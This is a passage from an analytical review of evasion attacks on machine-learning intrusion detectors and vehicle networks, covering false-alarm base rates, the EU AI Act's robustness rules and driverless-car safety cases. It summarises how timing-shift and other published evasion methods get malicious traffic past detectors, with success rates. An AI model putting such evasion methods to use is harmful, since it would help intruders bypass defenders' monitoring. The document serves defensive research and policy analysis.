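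Restricting an attack to valid records might not weaken it much. Sheatsley and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, found that network constraints didn't significantly improve robustness. The only way to be sure in a particular case is to alter the packets and extract the features again.

### Attacks on packets

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) reviews attacks on traffic by Han and colleagues (2021), Tan and colleagues (2022) and Yan and colleagues (2024), as well as the TANTRA attack (2022). *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) gives the evasion rate for Han and colleagues' attack.

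| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Reported evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Packet timing, plus extra packets | Knowledge of how the detector extracts features, and a substitute model | Over 97% |
| Tan and colleagues | Outgoing packets | The classifier's answers, as feedback | At least 64.2% on most classifiers |
| Yan and colleagues | Traffic samples | The detector's labels for test samples | Over 75% on average |
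| TANTRA | Delays between packets | A recording of harmless traffic from the target network | 99.99% on average |

These rates aren't comparable, because the researchers used different detectors and traffic, but they show that the constraints on real traffic don't rule out evasion. An attack's practicality also depends on the access it requires. TANTRA never contacts the detector, but the attacker first needs a recording of traffic inside the target network. Yan and colleagues' attacker doesn't need a recording but has to send test samples and learn how the detector labelled them. An outsider often can't see those labels, and a defender could notice the long series of similar samples.

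Ennaji and colleagues' own attack needs less access than any of these. It applies to industrial networks, where detectors often group packets into fixed time windows and calculate statistics for each window. If a packet leaves at 2.05 seconds instead of 1.95, a detector with two-second windows counts it in the next window. The delay changes both windows' packet counts, byte totals and timing statistics without changing the packets' contents or order.

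The attacker only has to control when their own packets leave. They don't query the detector or need a recording of harmless traffic, but they do have to guess the length and starting point of the windows. The researchers tested the attack on recordings from two collections, ToN-IoT and DataSense. The table gives some of the results when packets could move by up to one second. The attack succeeded if the detector no longer flagged a window it had flagged before.

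| Malicious traffic | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 86.7% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 5.7% | 61.4% | 7.0% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6.1% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both collections include distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines overload a target, but the results for them are very different. The DataSense attacks tied up connections by sending a few packets over a long time, so moving one packet could change a window's statistics a lot. When Raj and colleagues altered flow records, the detectors' F1 scores fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance but by only 0.04% for repeated password guessing. An average over all attack types is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from any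 one of them.

The success rates for individual windows overstate what an intruder would gain. Some of the windows counted as successes were empty because the attack had moved their packets into neighbouring windows, where the detector could still flag them. An intruder also has to avoid an alarm in every window, just as someone hiding a road sign has to fool the car throughout its approach. If the detector would normally flag 20 windows of an intrusion, and each has an independent 96.3% chance of evasion, the chance of evading all 20 is about 47%. At the 40.7% rate for ransomware, the chance of evading even five windows is about 1%.

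Larger shifts in timing are also easier to notice. A check for unexpected packet times missed 92% of the altered backdoor traffic when packets could move by up to a tenth of a second, but only 34% when they could move by up to a second.

The researchers edited the times in recorded traffic instead of running live attacks. The recordings can't show how the other machines would have responded to the new timing or whether the intrusion would still have worked.

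### False alarms and base rates

Real networks carry far more benign than malicious traffic, so even a small false alarm rate produces many false alerts. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of benign flows, and that 100 flows in a million are malicious. The detector catches 99 of the malicious flows but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones, so only about one alert in 102 is real.

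In general, if a share p of flows is malicious, the detector catches a share d of those and it flags a share f of benign flows, then

share of alerts that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, the 10,098 alerts take about 840 hours. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 for half the alerts to be real.

This problem often doesn't show up in test data. If half of the million flows were malicious, the same detector would produce 495,000 true alerts and 5,000 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be true. Kumar and colleagues used evenly balanced data for two of their three datasets, and about 30% of the records in Alatawi's mixed test set were malicious.

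Base rates matter especially for defences that work by flagging more traffic. Soltani and colleagues propose a detector with two layers. The first combines several classifiers. If it labels a flow "benign", the second checks the flow with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct benign records, and flags the flow if its reconstruction error is larger than 95% of the errors on a validation set.

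If all the validation records are benign, this threshold will flag about 5% of benign flows by design. If the first layer is the detector from the example and the two layers make independent errors, the second layer will flag about 49,500 of the 989,901 benign flows that the first passes. But it can catch at most one more attack, because the first layer missed only one.

Evading the first layer leaves more attacks for the second to catch. If evasion has cut the first layer's detection rate to 50%, the second layer can catch at most 50 more attacks, still with at least 990 extra false alerts for each one.

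Soltani and colleagues' two-layer system may raise too many false alarms on the UNSW-NB15 dataset. On unmodified data, its F1 score was 73.6%, compared with 81.5% for a simple method that labels each record according to the most similar training records. Its score rose to 79.8% in the test with altered attacks. A system that flags too many records would show this pattern if the altered attacks increased the share of malicious records. On another dataset, NSL-KDD, the system had the best F1 score both with and without attacks.

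Alatawi's undefended detectors also show a trade-off between evasion and false alarms. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had the lowest attack success rate of the fifteen. Its other scores imply that it flagged about 6% of normal traffic, while the random forest flagged less than 1%. By the calculation used earlier for the average, about 25% of altered attacks got past LightGBM and 71% past the random forest. A false alarm rate of 6% would produce about 60,000 false alerts in the million-flow example. Few organisations could investigate that many, so the random forest might be more useful unless evasion was common.

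A second layer that rechecked alerts instead of benign flows would reduce false alarms, but it would also give an intruder another chance to get an attack labelled "benign". The same trade-off arises when a car's camera and lidar disagree.

Papers on evasion should report the false alarm rate on realistic traffic as well as the attack success rate. A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.03 could be very valuable or almost unusable, depending on how many harmless flows it flags.

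### Do real attackers use these methods?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that academic research on adversarial examples has drifted away from what attackers do. The paper grew out of a July 2022 seminar, which they say opened with a survey of people who build machine-learning systems. They argue that abundant evidence shows real attackers using simple tactics against such systems, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

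Later papers applied this argument to intrusion detectors. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews had ignored how modern models change over time. If a company retrains its detector every week, an attack designed against last week's version may fail.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that gradient attacks are practical. An outsider doesn't have the detector's parameters, can't query it freely and can't change closely related features independently. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple, blind changes that need neither a model nor queries. It also argues that most defences against gradient attacks give too little protection to justify their drawbacks.

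These are good reasons to doubt that intruders have used white-box attacks, but they could have done so without anyone knowing. An intrusion that evades a detector produces no alert, and investigators who discover it later may see what the intruder sent without learning how the intruder chose it. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence against the use of white-box attacks than it would be for an attack that always leaves traces.

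Attackers can also evade a classifier without calculating gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could make random changes, test the results and keep the best one. A gradient helps to find the important parts of a file sooner. Ennaji and colleagues' attack on timing also works without a gradient. So Apruzzese and colleagues can be right about attackers' methods even if evasion is a real problem. A company that accepts their argument should still test its detectors against delays, padding and other simple changes.

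A successful evasion may also achieve less than an experiment suggests. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, whereas in practice the models are part of larger systems. Kumar and colleagues mention that traditional industrial detectors, such as Snort and Suricata, mainly match traffic against rules or the signatures of known attacks. A change in timing might get a known attack past a neural network, but a signature that matches the packets' contents would still catch it.

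Recent reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) support the view that attackers prefer familiar methods. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November 2026, deals with attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software designed for authorised security tests, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses.

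Earlier that month, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. In a speech quoted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), he said the danger was that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, not that AI had "invented new ways to attack us".

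The reported attacks exploited ordinary security flaws, and Martin's articles don't mention anyone using adversarial examples to evade a detector. An intruder who can get in through an unpatched server has little reason to study the company's intrusion detector. The articles are therefore evidence about what attackers find worthwhile, but not about how well detectors would resist evasion.

AI agents could change this by doing the skilled work that evasion requires. In experiments by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, agents wrote working attacks on some published image defences. An agent could similarly train a substitute detector, try thousands of traffic patterns on it and keep the ones that worked. Without the real detector's parameters, it still couldn't calculate that detector's gradients, and it would have to find out which features the detector used. The need for expert labour is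 therefore becoming less of an obstacle to evasion, but outsiders' lack of access remains one.

### Detectors inside vehicles

Modern cars have internal networks too. Dozens of small computers control the brakes, engine, steering and other parts, and many of them communicate over a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Each message has an identifier that shows what kind of data it contains and, in the classic version, up to eight bytes of data. Every computer on the bus receives every message. The basic standard has no way to verify which computer sent a message, so an attacker who takes over one computer can imitate another.

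An in-vehicle intrusion detector monitors these messages for signs of an attack. The attacker doesn't have to fool a camera, lidar or any other sensor, but does need a way into the car's network, perhaps through the diagnostic port or a component with a wireless connection.

Many CAN messages repeat at fixed intervals, so unusual timing can reveal an attack. Suppose a computer reports the car's speed every 10 milliseconds. An attacker who adds false reports at the same rate cuts the average gap between reports to 5 milliseconds. This is the kind of side effect that Pierazzi and colleagues describe, because the attacker wanted to change only the reported speed. To keep the message rate normal, the attacker would also have to silence the real computer, which is harder.

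The attacker has much more freedom over the data in a message and can set each bit as they like, so the gap between feature space and traffic space is small for a detector that reads the data directly. But the false value must be wrong enough to affect the car. A reported speed that rises from 50 to 80 km/h over a minute looks like gentle acceleration. A detector that reads only this message has no basis for flagging it, but one that also reads the speed of each wheel could flag the mismatch.

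Comparing related values makes an attack harder but not impossible. Ennaji and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Zizzo and colleagues tested a detector that predicted how sensor readings at a water-treatment plant should change. Zizzo's group could hide real attacks by falsifying readings from an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors they considered. They had access to the detector's gradients, and a water plant changes much more slowly than a car, so the result doesn't show how many messages an attacker would have to falsify in a vehicle.

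False alarms are an even bigger problem in a car than in an office network. If the car's data bus carries 2,000 messages a second, a detector that checks each message makes 7.2 million decisions an hour. A false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 720 an hour. To average one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving, the rate would have to be 1 in 7.2 billion.

A detector that judges a whole second of traffic at a time makes fewer decisions, so it can reach the same target with a false alarm rate of 1 in 3.6 million. However, a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in that second, so the detector might flag a false braking command only after the car has started to brake.

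A car also has no security analyst on board to check alerts. If the detector automatically blocks suspicious messages, a false alarm could stop a genuine braking command. Recording the event, warning the manufacturer or switching off a non-essential function is safer, but none of these would stop an attack already under way. The manufacturer could also receive many false reports. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day with one false alarm per 1,000 hours, would send 1,000 every day.

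## What safety rules and safety arguments ask of robustness

Engineers can measure how often a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms, but those measurements don't determine how much robustness is enough. Lawmakers and standards bodies have so far left most of that decision to manufacturers. They ask for evidence that a product is acceptably safe but don't set a minimum robust accuracy.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

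The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets detailed technical requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under paragraph 5, a high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

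Paragraph 4 covers unintentional problems. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment, and developers may use backup systems to achieve this. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues describe a similar division in machine-learning research between adversarial robustness and natural robustness, which often concerns distribution shift. A company needs evidence of both, because a network such as CARD-Deck can handle shifted images well but have almost no resistance to attack.

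Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify a perturbation set, an attack or a test dataset. Developers must state their system's accuracy and how they measured it, and the Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks. Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and want their analysis to inform the technical standards that will fill in the details.

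Even with a threshold, whether a network passed would depend on the choice of test. Talluri tested leading image classifiers with several kinds of attack and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. A network whose average score passes a 60% threshold could therefore have a worst-case score well below it.

### Which systems Article 15 covers

Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A model already on sale by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities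 must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Article 15 of the AI Act largely does not apply to cars, even though their AI can endanger people. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component, because a car that steers unexpectedly could cause a collision. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the EU's main vehicle-safety laws in Section B. Under Article 2(2), only a few parts of the Act, not including Article 15, apply to products in that section.

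The high-risk requirements can still apply to cars through vehicle law. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII* reproduces the provisions that amend the sectoral laws so that future rules take these requirements into account. The amendments have applied since 27 July 2026. EU lawmakers expect the sectoral laws to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course", but they set no date for cars. For industrial machinery, which also moved to Section B in 2026, the new AI requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

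Most intrusion detectors also fall outside Article 15. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so a detector that only protects a power company's network isn't high-risk on that ground.

The exclusion may not extend to detectors inside regulated products. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits the exclusion to critical infrastructure and says that a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, also notes that systems outside the infrastructure category may still be high-risk as part of a product. The table applies these rules to some examples.

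| AI system | Does Article 15 apply directly? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in road-traffic management | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Lane assistance in a car | No, but future vehicle rules must take its requirements into account | No date set |
| Intrusion detector used only to protect a power company's network | No | – |
| Intrusion detector in a lift, if its failure could injure someone | Probably, if the lift requires third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
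| Intrusion detector on an ordinary office network | Generally no | – |

Some developers will be able to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets general security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets those general requirements, and has a declaration of conformity to that effect, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. How thoroughly anyone tests such a system against adversarial examples will depend on how assessors apply general security rules to a trained model.

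### Vehicle standards and the NIST taxonomy

ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must work out what the AI has to do for the vehicle to be safe, choose suitable data, test the result and present the evidence in a safety argument. They must also keep checking the system once it is in use.

UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, is binding in the countries that apply it, including EU members. A manufacturer must have a certified process for managing cyber risks, assess the threats to each type of vehicle, test its countermeasures and monitor for attacks after sale. The regulation mainly concerns interference with a car's electronics and data, so it is less clear how far it covers attacks such as a sticker on a road sign.

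NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences and discusses the defences' limits, but it imposes no requirements. None of these three documents sets a minimum robust accuracy.

### The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two regulations, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global ones for fully autonomous driving systems. One sets conditions for approving vehicles, and it covers categories including cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other is a Global Technical Regulation, a form of UN rule that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

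Both rely on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and must have a safety management system. The proposal for the technical regulation calls for tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, followed by monitoring once the vehicles are in use (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but described them as a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

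A safety case can depend on more than a network's robustness. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a printed sign can't make its car brake hard on a motorway. It might support the claim by showing that the detector rarely reports false stop signs and that the planning software ignores stop signs wherever the map shows a motorway. The map check could be the stronger evidence, because someone with a printer can't change the map and engineers can test the check without finding the printed pattern most likely to fool the detector. But the car would then also ignore a real stop sign at roadworks.

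Attack results are poorly suited to a safety case because the manufacturer needs to show that at most a certain share of attacks can succeed. Only a certificate can show this, and only for the input changes it covers.

### Why robust accuracy is not a failure rate

A robust accuracy of 70% doesn't mean that a car will misread 30% of the signs it passes. It means that 30% of the test images were misclassified originally or have at least one permitted change that would cause an error. How much harm this leads to depends on how often someone attacks, whether the attack affects the whole vehicle and whether anyone gets hurt:

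expected injuries = attempts × P(model fooled) × P(vehicle acts dangerously, if the model is fooled) × P(injury, if the vehicle acts dangerously)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a fleet passes 100 million signs a year and attackers have altered one in a million of them, which gives 100 attempts. If 30% of the attempts fool the sign classifier, the vehicle acts dangerously in 10% of those cases, and 5% of the dangerous actions injure someone, the expected number of injuries is 100 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.15 a year. The other rows change some of these assumptions.

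| Scenario | Attempts a year | Model fooled | Vehicle acts dangerously | Someone is injured | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, robust accuracy 70% | 100 | 30% | 10% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Robust accuracy rises to 85% | 100 | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0.075 |
| The vehicle also checks signs against a map | 100 | 30% | 1% | 5% | 0.015 |
| Someone publishes a pattern that works | 10,000 | 90% | 10% | 5% | 45 |

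Robust accuracy is 70% in every row except the second, but expected injuries range from 0.015 to 45 a year, a factor of 3,000. In this example, adding a map check reduces harm more than halving the classifier's failures under attack does.

The success rate in the last row can be 90% because attackers can test patterns in advance and use only those that work, and because a printed pattern may lie outside the perturbation set that the 70% figure is based on.

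Errors on unaltered signs matter too. If the classifier had a clean accuracy of 99.9%, the fleet would misread about 100,000 unaltered signs a year, compared with 30 altered ones at the starting point. Most of those errors would probably be brief and harmless, but a manufacturer that traded clean accuracy for robustness could easily cause more injuries than it prevented.

The number of attempts is the hardest figure to estimate. Talluri found no prospective field studies of adversarial incidents among the nine sources in his review. The monitoring that Regulation No. 155 requires could eventually help, if manufacturers can recognise such attacks and share what they find. Even a good count might soon be out of date, because people are more likely to try an attack once they have seen it work, whereas a natural hazard such as snow is equally common however well cars handle it.

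For intrusion detectors, the result also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of evading detection, an intruder who can try 100 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. If the security team blocks the intruder after the first alert, the chance remains 3%, even though the detector is equally robust in both cases.

### Waymo's crash record

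Crash statistics count harm directly, so they can be used without estimating each of these probabilities. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is strong evidence of safety in the traffic, weather and road layouts the cars have encountered, and much better evidence of everyday safety than any laboratory robustness score.

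The record also provides some evidence about attacks, since it includes any injury crashes that attackers caused. Attacks evidently haven't been common and harmful enough to cancel out the cars' advantage. Suppose a fleet had driven 270 million miles, and investigators had checked every crash and found none caused by an attack. The rate of such crashes would be below about one in 90 million miles, with 95% confidence.

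But that limit would apply only while attacks stayed as rare as they had been. If attempts became 100 times as common, the same evidence would be consistent with up to one such crash in 900,000 miles. We also can't tell from the record how likely a single attempt is to succeed unless we know how many people have tried. If nobody has tried, success rates of 1% and 100% fit the data equally well. Even after ten known failures, the success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

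Attacks could also cause many crashes in a short time. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes independently, but the cars in a fleet may all run the same software. A pattern that fools one car would probably fool the others until the company noticed and changed the software.
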